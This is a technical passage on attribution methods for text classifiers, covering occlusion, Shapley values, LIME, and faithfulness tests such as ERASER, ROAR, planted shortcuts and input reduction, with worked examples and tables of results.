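The second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." illustrates the difference. Kim and colleagues' classifier rates the sentence positive with probability 0.979, which falls to 0.890 when padding replaces the comma, so the comma scores 0.089. The other method averages the classifier's output over the words BERT predicts in that position, weighted by their probabilities. BERT gives "a" a probability of only 0.009, with a classifier output of 0.977, and "not" only 0.002, with an output of 0.457. If the comma itself had all the remaining probability, the average output would be 0.978 and the comma would score about 0.001.

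For content words, replacement can give a different result from deletion. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", deletion gives "forced" a low score because the other words are enough to keep the review negative. The 100 replacements for "forced" sampled from BERT included "familiar", "cold", "warm" and "beautiful". With "familiar" or "cold", the classifier remained certain that the review was negative, but with "warm" or "beautiful" it put the probability of a negative review below 0.001. Both scores are right about this classifier, because it didn't need "forced" to reach its verdict, but a different adjective in the same place could have reversed it.

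Averaging over the whole vocabulary would take 30,522 classifier runs per word. Kim and colleagues dropped candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 on average and produced almost the same scores. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced their results with only the ten most likely candidates. A 30-word sentence still takes 300 classifier runs this way, compared with 30 at one run per word.

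Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to prompts. They keep the token's position but let any token in the vocabulary fill it. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's response when the actual token is known and its probability when the token is unknown. The model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it doesn't directly give the probability of a word given the text on both sides. The analyst can calculate that probability from the same model using Bayes' rule, by multiplying each candidate's probability given the earlier text by the probability of the later text given that candidate, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

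### When the replacement restores the word

A language model can often guess the missing word, and then the "removed" word is still there in most of the average. Let q be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and m the average output over all the other candidates. The average is then q · f(y | x) + (1 − q) · m, so on the probability scale the score is

(1 − q) · (f(y | x) − m)

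In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the word's score cannot exceed 0.021, whatever the classifier does with the word. "Hot" in "hot air balloons" has a probability of 0.9997, which limits its score to 0.0003. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero each time.

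This problem is common. Across three datasets, Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction was the missing word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time, with an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86 when it was correct. At those probabilities, the formula keeps only 14% to 19% of the difference between the original word and its alternatives. Replacing a word with a synonym has much the same effect. If the rest of a review is clearly enthusiastic, the likely replacements for "superb" will be enthusiastic too, and swapping them in will hardly change the output.

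Whether this is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. Harbecke and Alt describe the score as the value of the information that a word adds. By that definition, a score near zero is correct for a word that anyone could fill in from the context, because the word adds little. But most people who look at a heatmap want to know which words the classifier used, and the classifier may well have relied on "hot" even though "air balloons" made it predictable. For that purpose, Pham and colleagues' objection is convincing.

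The scores also depend on which language model supplies the replacement words. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged, the score for "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score for "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. Presumably, ordinary BERT supplied words from other subjects, while the further-trained version supplied words used in film reviews.

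### Is the classifier reacting to the missing word or to the gap?

A text with a word removed may lie outside the training distribution, meaning it is unlike the texts the model learned from. Kim and colleagues point out that networks tend to be less confident on such inputs. Every removal then lowers the probability a little, so even a comma looks important.

The reaction can also favour one class. Harbecke and Alt note that if a sentiment classifier treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review, many words in a positive review will get high scores, while words in a negative review will get scores near zero, regardless of their meaning. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they covered irrelevant parts of the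 image and left the tumour visible.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts missing. A developer can run a similar check on text by deleting random words from a few hundred reviews and seeing whether the share of negative labels rises. To correct the bias, they apply a small linear adjustment to the logits, trained to recover the model's original prediction from the incomplete input. This takes little compute and doesn't require the model's weights. It reduced the bias on medical exam questions as well as on scans, though the main test of its effect on LIME and Shapley scores used brain scans. The corrected scores describe the classifier with the adjustment, which is slightly different from the system that made the original prediction.

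Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise a more basic objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that the score correctly measures the effect of replacing the word, but they are concerned that accidents of training may determine its size. In their example, a developer trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then scores each word by subtracting the model's output for the mask token from its output for the word. The model never saw the mask during that training. If one training run happens to give the mask a 0.3 probability of being positive and another gives it 0.8, a word with an output of 0.95 scores 0.65 in the first and 0.15 in the second. People expect the score to reflect what the model learned about the word, but here much of it comes from the random starting weights.

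*OmniTrace* (2026) measured how much the replacement itself can lower a model's scores. Hiding a random text passage by giving all its tokens the same average embedding lowered the log-probability of the output by 1.70 nats (units of log-probability) per token, whichever passage was hidden. This made each output token about 5.5 times less probable. Using blank tokens instead lowered the log-probability by only 0.03 nats per token, a factor of 1.03. The average embedding was evidently much further from the model's usual input than a blank was, and the experimenters did not use it for text.

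Sources disagree about whether a mask token is a suitable replacement for a word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) claims too broadly that masking a word in a prompt removes its meaning without putting the input outside the training distribution. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs say this requires a model that learned to predict masked tokens, because the mask comes to mean "no information here" only through that training. Most generative language models never had it. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) avoid masks for such models because the outputs degenerate, and instead delete words or replace them with words from other texts. Masking is doubtful even for BERT after further training as a classifier. Kim and colleagues excluded the mask from their comparison because it never appears in that second stage.

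A developer who controls the training can include incomplete texts in it. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete ones rose by as much as 22.9 points. In ordinary classifiers the mask token and the attention mask had done the least damage, but after this training the choice of method made almost no difference. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, leave half of each training batch intact and mask anything from none to all of the words in the other half. Training this way produces a new model, so its scores can't explain the decisions of a classifier already in use.

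The problem may be smaller for single words than argued above. Pham and colleagues measured, in percentage points, how much accuracy BERT classifiers lost on three datasets.

| | Film-review sentences | Sentence pairs | Long passages with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the words deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

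They conclude that deleting a single word rarely confuses a classifier, and they found no evidence that replacing words with a language model's suggestions gives better single-word scores than deleting them. However, accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. Replacing the comma with padding gave the comma a score of 0.089, even though the review was still classified as positive.

### Words that share or reverse an effect

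Even with a perfect way of removing words, removing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. In the tanh classifier from the gradient section, removing either "superb" or "moving" alone lowers the output by only 0.024, but removing both lowers it by 0.802. As a result, a review full of strong evidence can produce a paler heatmap than a review with a single good word.

Redundancy can also make a word's score jump when someone edits a different word. Suppose we replace "moving", which has an embedding of 2, with a synonym that has an embedding of 0.5. The classifier's output falls only from 0.9996 to 0.991, and the label stays positive. But little else now supports the prediction, so removing "superb" lowers the output by 0.387, about 16 times as much as before the replacement. The classifier still processes "superb" in the same way, and the leave-one-out score is still correct.

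Negation causes a different failure. Here are invented outputs for a short review and its reduced versions.

| Text | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| The film is not bad | 0.80 |
| The film is bad | 0.05 |
| The film is not | 0.40 |
| The film is | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.75 and "bad" a score of 0.40. These scores add up to 1.15, although removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.30. Leave-one-out also makes "bad" look like evidence for a positive review, which it is only when "not" is present. Adding "bad" to "The film is" lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.05.

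The direct solution is to remove both words at once, and Kim and colleagues extended their formula to do this. However, the analyst has to know which words to test together, and a 30-word sentence has 435 pairs and more than a billion subsets. Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. This search can find redundant words together, but it does not measure how much each word contributes.

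### Combining many removals: Shapley values and LIME

To compute Shapley values, start with an empty text and add the words in a random order, each in its original position. Credit each word with the change in output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Equivalently, for a text with n words,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

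where the sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In every order, the credits add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one, so the Shapley values do too.

LIME instead creates versions of the text with random words removed and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for them, usually giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The results below for the tanh classifier use every possible subset of words and, for LIME, weight them all equally.

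| | superb | moving | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.048 |
| Shapley values | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.070 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.055 | 0.956 |

Both methods find the two redundant words that leave-one-out misses, but they do less well with "not bad". If "The film is" always stays in place, Shapley values and the same equally weighted LIME both give "not" 0.325 and "bad" −0.025. The scores now add up to 0.30, as they should, but "bad" seems irrelevant because its negative effect alone and its positive effect after "not" almost cancel. With LIME, the problem is at least detectable, since its linear model predicts 0.59 for the full sentence and the classifier outputs 0.80. One number per word cannot fully describe a phrase whose words change each other's effect.

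Most texts have too many words for exact calculation, so software averages over a random sample of word orders, which adds random error to the scores. Across the six possible orders of the three words in the tanh classifier, the credit for "superb" ranges from 0.024 when it comes last to 0.964 when it comes first, with a standard deviation of 0.44. An average over 100 random orders therefore has a standard error of about 0.044, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. "Superb" and "moving" have equal Shapley values, but a sample might score either one higher. For a 30-word sentence, 100 orders need about 3,000 forward passes.

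Pham and colleagues used 1,000 samples per text for LIME. If the outputs vary by about 0.3 around the linear fit, each score has a standard error of roughly 2 × 0.3/√1000, or 0.019, so small scores are hard to tell apart from zero. Before attributing a change in scores to an edit of the text, the analyst should run the method twice on the original with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance.

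Removing several words at once also worsens the problem of strange inputs. LIME typically removes half the words, which is why Pham and colleagues measured the large losses of accuracy in the last row of their results. In their retraining tests, replacing the missing words with BERT's guesses slightly improved LIME, but it brought no such improvement when single words were replaced. Shapley values even use texts with only one word left, and the credit of 0.964 for "superb" comes from such a text. A language model could fill in the other words, but Harbecke and Alt expect its errors to grow as more words go missing.

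### When to use occlusion

Occlusion is the only option if the analyst can see outputs but not gradients. It is also preferable when the question concerns an actual edit, such as whether a verdict depends on a name or an insult, because the analyst can make that edit and measure the result, which a gradient only estimates. The case for occlusion is stronger if the classifier was trained on masked texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained such classifiers for 16 datasets and found that occlusion-based scores were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones.

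Gradients are often the better starting point for long documents. Leave-one-out requires running the model hundreds of times on such texts, and Harbecke and Alt expect removing one word to make little difference. An analyst can use gradients to find promising passages and then remove whole phrases or sentences, which have larger effects than single words. Gradients also suit scoring thousands of texts, provided that the analyst has the model's weights and checks for saturation.

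For an ordinary classifier and short texts, deleting one word at a time is a sensible default because it takes little compute and needs no second model. If every word scores close to zero but the prediction is confident, redundancy is a likely cause, and Shapley values or removing several words together can test for it. The analysis is also worth repeating with a second removal method, because Basu and Chakraborty found that the choice of method can change whether an explanation is judged faithful. A word that scores high under both deletion and infill is less likely to owe its score to the way it was removed.

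## Checking whether the scores describe the model

The removal methods that produce occlusion scores can also test any attribution. If a classifier relied on the highest-scoring words, removing them should change its output more than removing other words. The comparison is necessary because removing almost anything from a short text has some effect.

### Removing the top words or keeping only them

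DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two measures that have become standard. Write x for the text, r for its top-scored words, and f for the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on the top words, and sufficiency close to zero, because those words alone are enough to reproduce the prediction.

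Suppose that in the sentence "A clever and moving film", "clever" and "moving" each add 1.5 to the positive logit's lead over the negative one, and the other words add nothing. The lead is 3, so the probability of positive is 0.953. Without either adjective, it is 0.5. Here are the results for two attributions, and the average over all ten pairs of words.

| Top two words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
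|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever, moving | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.953 | 0.000 |
| clever, film | 0.818 | 0.135 | 0.818 | 0.135 |
| Random pair | 0.826 | 0.126 | 0.736 | 0.217 |

The second attribution ranks a useless word second. Its comprehensiveness of 0.135 is only slightly above the 0.126 average for a random pair of words, so it is weak evidence that the attribution describes the model. Without that comparison, 0.135 could be mistaken for a modest success.

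Real classifiers are less orderly. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) used integrated gradients to rank the words in "The beautiful images and solemn words", part of a positive film review, then removed them in order, starting with the highest-ranked. The table gives the probability the classifier assigned to the positive label.

| Words removed so far | Unknown-word token | Deletion |
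|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| beautiful | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| beautiful, images | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 0.717 | 0.880 |
| The same three and "The" | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| All except "words" | 0.948 | 0.946 |

After the third removal, the classifier's confidence rises again, even though less of the review remains. Given only the lowest-ranked word, "words", the classifier outputs a probability of 0.946. The word's sufficiency is therefore 0.045, which would look excellent without a comparison.

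Testers often average comprehensiveness over different numbers of removed words, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) adds up the drops after removing one word, two words and so on up to L words, and divides by L + 1. For this sentence and L = 5, the same attribution and classifier give an AOPC of 0.082 when removed words are replaced with the unknown-word token and 0.040 when they are deleted.

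Deletion tests also can't rank classifiers by how interpretable they are. Crothers and colleagues masked words in online comments until the label changed. BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained differently, were about equally good at detecting toxic comments (macro F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7). But RoBERTa's label never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT, and this lowered its faithfulness score to 11.8, compared with BERT's 30.4. About 91% of the comments were not toxic, and removing words from an inoffensive comment is unlikely to make it offensive. Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's low score may even reflect a strength. They accept deletion tests for comparing attributions of the same model.

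### An advantage for occlusion

If r contains one word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks the word with the highest score first, so no other method can beat it if the test removes words in the same way. This would be true even if the scores mostly reflected the classifier's reaction to gaps in the text, because the test would contain the same error.

The advantage isn't guaranteed for larger sets. In the earlier tanh classifier, leave-one-out gives "superb" and "moving" only 0.024 each, although removing both lowers the output by 0.802. Suppose another word adds 0.03 without passing through tanh. Leave-one-out then ranks this word first, and removing it together with "superb" lowers the output by only 0.054. Integrated gradients ranks "superb" and "moving" first, so removing its top two words lowers the output by 0.802.

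This advantage may not matter to someone who wants to know what would happen if a moderator cut certain words, since the test measures that. It matters much more when the aim is to find which kind of attribution best describes the model, because a high score for occlusion then partly shows that two removal experiments agree. A comparison is fairer if it includes a different removal method or a test that doesn't remove words.

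### Retraining after removal

Accuracy may drop after removal because information is missing or because the damaged input is unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these causes for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-scored part of every training and test image with an uninformative value and trains a new model on the altered training images. The new model has seen such images in training, so any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. They repeated the training five times for each attribution method and each amount of removal. Many popular methods were no better than choosing pixels to remove at random.

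ROAR gives a clear result only when accuracy falls below the level for random removal. If accuracy stays high, either the attribution missed the important features or the data contained other features that were just as good. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves enough to identify the sentiment. A faithful attribution may give "liked" a low score because the original model didn't rely on it, but the retrained model can learn to use it.

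Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to text and addressed this problem in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. Their Recursive ROAR masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, trains a new model, computes new scores from that model, and masks another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful attribution should give "liked" a high score, so that the next round masks it too. On artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative and interchangeable, Recursive ROAR matched the correct order of removal, but ordinary ROAR did not.

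Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested attention, saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention. No method was consistently best. They scored each method by the area between its curve and the random curve, as a percentage of the best possible area. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 33% and saliency 26% on film-review sentences, but on an artificial question-answering task integrated gradients scored 42% and saliency 58%. They concluded that integrated gradients was rarely worth using, given that it needed about 50 times as much computation. The recursive step also made a difference on real data. On a set of long medical records, saliency showed detectable faithfulness with recursive ROAR but not with ordinary ROAR.

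### Does retraining test the model or the data?

ROAR tests an attribution on a retrained model rather than the model that produced it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that this confuses what the original model learned, which is all an attribution should describe, with what the data contain. ROAR rewards an attribution for finding every feature that any model could use, including those the original model ignored. Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores each round, which removes more of the usable information left in the data, but after the first round the scores describe the retrained models rather than the original.

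Signed scores can distort the test further. Suppose many film reviews contain both praise and criticism, and the analyst scores each review's words for its own label. ROAR then removes "great" from positive reviews and "dull" from negative ones, leaving "dull" in the positive reviews and "great" in the negative ones. The new classifier can learn that "dull" means positive and become very accurate, so the attribution fails the test even though it found the right words. Removing words by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, avoids the problem. The RoBERTa results above used unsigned scores, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

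Cai and colleagues tested three gradient methods on three image datasets. With 90% of each image removed, all three did worse than random under ROAR. When they instead kept only the highest-scored 10% of each image and retrained on that, integrated gradients came first on every dataset. Another version freezes the original network's hidden layers and retrains only the final classification layer. It used a tenth of the training data and ran about 100 times faster than full retraining. Its results are also easier to relate to the original model, because most of that model is unchanged.

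The argument that ROAR measures the data as well as the model is convincing, but the case for the replacement is weaker. Cai and colleagues count it in favour of their tests that integrated gradients wins, as its theory predicts, but the tests are supposed to establish whether it deserves to win. Retraining on only the top-scoring words can also leak the label. Suppose an attribution gives its top score to "the" in every positive review and to "a" in every negative one. A model retrained on those words alone would be almost perfect, even if neither word had influenced the original classifier. The experiments also covered only images, and on a larger image set integrated gradients did barely better than random for a transformer, the same kind of network as BERT. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR results have a persistent bias linked to how blurred a heatmap is.

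### Planting the answer

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses planted tokens, so the experimenters already know which tokens the tested classifier uses and don't need to remove tokens or rely on a substitute model. They used short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. Besides single tokens, they planted two kinds of two-token shortcut. In one, a token determines the label only if another special token is also present, and in the other, the order of two tokens determines the label. They also added some tokens from the two-token shortcuts to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a token's presence alone would not reveal the label.

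The measure is the share of planted tokens among the top one or two words, depending on the size of the shortcut. Here are the results for the short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
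| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Saliency was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. Doing well with one token did not mean a method would do well with two, and on full-length reviews gradient × input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 for the LSTM. LIME was the most consistent across the two models, but it needed 3,000 altered copies of each text.

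Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking their L2 norm reduced saliency from 0.99 to 0.41. On the two-token shortcut, LIME scored 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the mask token, which BERT doesn't see while learning to classify.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider planted shortcuts more valid than the other earlier approaches they examined, but they warn that a model may behave quite differently on texts without a shortcut. A token that determines the label by itself is also unusually easy to find. In most reviews, the evidence is spread over many words, and a method that always finds the planted token may still divide the credit badly among those words. The published results also come from a single training run per model, so small differences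 between methods may not be meaningful.

The good results for saliency don't extend to newer models either. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on full-length film reviews. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained when they kept only the top words, then subtracted how much remained when they removed those words. Random scores got 1.5, plain gradients 0.1 and integrated gradients 11.1.

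### Training the classifier for the test

If the classifier has learned to handle missing words, a deletion test needs neither retraining nor planted tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used masked training for this purpose. On fully masked texts, ordinary RoBERTa classifiers did worse than always picking the most common class would, while those with masked training did equally well. In a statistical test on the models' internal values, masked texts also resembled, with few exceptions, what these models had seen in training.

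They then masked the top-scored tokens step by step, recomputing the scores each time, and compared the fall in performance with the fall under random masking. The table shows the area between the two curves, where a larger area means a more faithful attribution. Unsigned versions rank words by the absolute value of their scores.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Artificial question answering |
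|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L2) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search unsurprisingly does well, because it searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance most. Leave-one-out does nearly the same thing one step at a time. On the film reviews, leave-one-out beats integrated gradients by almost 20 points, but by only 3 when both use unsigned scores. The sign also explains much of the difference between leave-one-out and saliency. A signed method can remove the evidence for a label and keep the evidence against it, which pushes the model towards the opposite answer. On the question-answering task,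 leave-one-out and integrated gradients perform almost equally.

The authors attribute occlusion's strong results to the training, which makes masked inputs familiar to the model. That is plausible, but they couldn't compare against ordinary classifiers, because the test is unreliable without masked training. Even with masked training, occlusion has a built-in advantage because it uses the same operation as the test. The results support using leave-one-out on a classifier trained this way, especially to predict what masking will do. They are weaker evidence that occlusion describes other classifiers better than gradients do.

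### How often do the top words beat random words?

Basu and Chakraborty compare every attribution with random sets of words of the same size. Their measure is a rescaled form of sufficiency, the share of the prediction that survives when only the top words remain:

retention = (f(r alone) − f(empty text)) / (f(x) − f(empty text))

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", attention scores are highest for "gorgeous" and "seductive". The classifier's probability that the review is positive is 0.78 for the whole text, 0.72 for those two words alone and 0.50 for an empty input, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The pair beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. When words from other texts fill the gaps, the probability drops to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

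Even a win rate of 92% is weak evidence for a single sentence. It means that four of the 50 random sets do at least as well as the set being tested. The p-value formula adds one to that count and divides by 51, which gives 5/51, or 0.098. The p-value can hardly get lower than this for a five-word sentence tested on a pair of words. Such a sentence has only ten pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws will be the tested pair itself, and each of these counts as doing at least as well. An analyst therefore needs many texts to reach a firm conclusion.

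Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were classifying short film reviews, classifying long ones, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used 500 texts per task and kept the top 20% of tokens. Changing the removal method shifted win rates by 8 to 9 percentage points on some short reviews and by up to 44 points on the sentence pairs. The largest shift was for attention scores on Llama 3.2, which won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion but only 42.6% when words from other texts filled the gaps. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%.

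The 44-point gap is not typical. Where deletion gave the higher win rate on short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. For attention, changing the method moved five of the 28 model-task combinations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. The direction of the gap also depended on text length. On long reviews, deletion usually gave the lower win rate, probably because keeping 20% of the words leaves a badly broken text.

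Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those were gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty call these worse than random. That is a fair description of some, such as GPT-2's gradient scores on the sentence pairs, which had a win rate of 29.5%. But a random attribution would fall below 50% about half the time, so a result such as 49.6% shows only that the scores were no better than chance.

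These main tests didn't include occlusion. In a smaller test with BERT, the better family of methods depended on review length, much as it had depended on the setting with the planted tokens. LIME significantly beat random words on 11.4% of short reviews, and the other three methods did so on none. On long reviews, gradient scores did so on 57.4% and LIME on none.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether attributions with high win rates agreed with the words people had marked as evidence. For each of three models, tested on about 400 sentence pairs, the correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. There is clearly no strong relationship, though samples of this size could miss a weak one.

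### Methods that keep more words

Random scores can also do best on a test if their average is high and the test rewards that. Soft-NS and Soft-NC adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to use all the scores instead of a top-k list. In Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. Soft-NS then measures how much closer the model's output is to the original output than it would be with every word removed. Soft-NC removes words with the same probabilities and measures how far the output moves. An attribution with higher average scores therefore keeps more words in Soft-NS and removes more in Soft-NC.

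Huang and Chan found this bias on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while DeepLIFT kept 20 words and got 0.087. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, scored slightly higher, at 0.138.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each attribution so that the new scores average to a fixed target π. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The first keeps 0.90 words on average and the second 1.40, although both rank the words in the same order. Taking square roots (α = ½) turns the first set into the second, so both methods get the same result.

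Huang and Chan repeated the corrected tests for 19 values of π, with Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on three classification and two text-generation datasets. Their method had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but it beat random scores by much more in one (0.919 against 0.779) than in the other (0.520 against 0.499). On short film reviews, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness for one of the models. No method was consistently best on sufficiency, and most beat random scores only when π was above 0.5, meaning that the sufficiency test kept more than half of the text.

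Occlusion had no general advantage here. Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's representation inside the model, and ReAGent, which replaces tokens with another model's suggestions, had lower average comprehensiveness than random scores in one of the two models. Only gradient × input ranked in the top three for sufficiency in both models. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the test still sets embeddings to zero. It also uses the scores as probabilities, which is likely to favor a method designed to produce well-spread scores.

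### A checking procedure

The following procedure tests attributions for one classifier on one kind of text. It doesn't test stability, which is a separate property.

1. Choose a few hundred texts like those the classifier will handle. Fix the output to explain and, for a prompted model, the exact prompt. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, rewording the prompt moved GPT-2's win rate for attention on short reviews from 73% to 43%.

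2. Compute the attributions, including at least one gradient method and one occlusion method if possible. Rank words by signed scores for all methods or by unsigned scores for all, since mixing the two can decide the result.

3. Create the control. For each text, draw at least 50 random sets with the same number of words as the top set. The same random sets can serve for every attribution method.

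4. Measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top words and for the random sets. Repeat this for several sizes, such as 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and with two removal methods. Basu and Chakraborty's version, with 500 texts and 50 random sets, took about 15 minutes per model and dataset on a single consumer graphics card.

5. Report the average difference from random and the win rate, with confidence intervals over the texts. Show the results separately for each label and for short and long texts. If the two removal methods disagree, report both.

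6. If the purpose is to find shortcuts, plant one in a copy of the training data, retrain, and check how often the attribution ranks the planted tokens first. Use a shortcut of the kind you suspect, because success with a single token doesn't guarantee success with a phrase.

7. Reject an attribution that doesn't clearly beat random scores, however sensible its heatmaps look. Repeat the check after retraining the classifier or moving to a different kind of text.

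## Removing the least important words: the test of Feng et al. (2018)

Deletion tests usually remove the words with the highest scores. Feng and colleagues removed the words with the lowest scores, one at a time, for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. They were often left with one or two words that meant nothing to a reader, rather than words that justified the prediction, yet the models' confidence stayed about the same.

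### How input reduction works

The procedure, which they named input reduction, has four steps.

1. Run the model on the full text and record its prediction y. The correct answer plays no part.
2. Score every word for y.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again. The scores keep their signs, so a word that counts against y goes before a word that has no effect.
4. If the prediction is still y, go back to step 2 with the shorter text. If it has changed, stop and keep the last text that produced y.

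Feng and colleagues define a word's importance as its leave-one-out score, but recomputing the scores after every deletion can take 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 forward passes for a ten-word question. They therefore used gradient × input, which scores all the remaining words with one forward and one backward pass. They report that this led to the same deletions as the exhaustive calculation.

Always deleting the lowest-scored word can end the process too early, because that deletion may change the prediction when deleting the second-lowest word would not. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which considers deleting any of the k lowest-scored words at each step and follows several shortened versions at once. For a text of L words, k is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so it is 5 for texts of eight words or more and falls to 1 at four words. Larger beams gave comparable results.

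### What was left, and what people made of it

The main experiments used three tasks with paired inputs, and the models were typical of the time.

- In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. The model was DrQA, which is built on an LSTM.
- In SNLI, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The model was BiMPM, also built on an LSTM.
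- In VQA, the model answers a question about an image. The model was Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, which combines an image network with an LSTM.

Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact. For SQuAD, a deletion counted as harmless only if the model still selected exactly the same span.

The reduced inputs averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the full validation sets, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

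To test whether the reduced inputs still contained enough information, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced inputs. Workers also saw each original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose the version they preferred. The SQuAD scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the rest are percentages.

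| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

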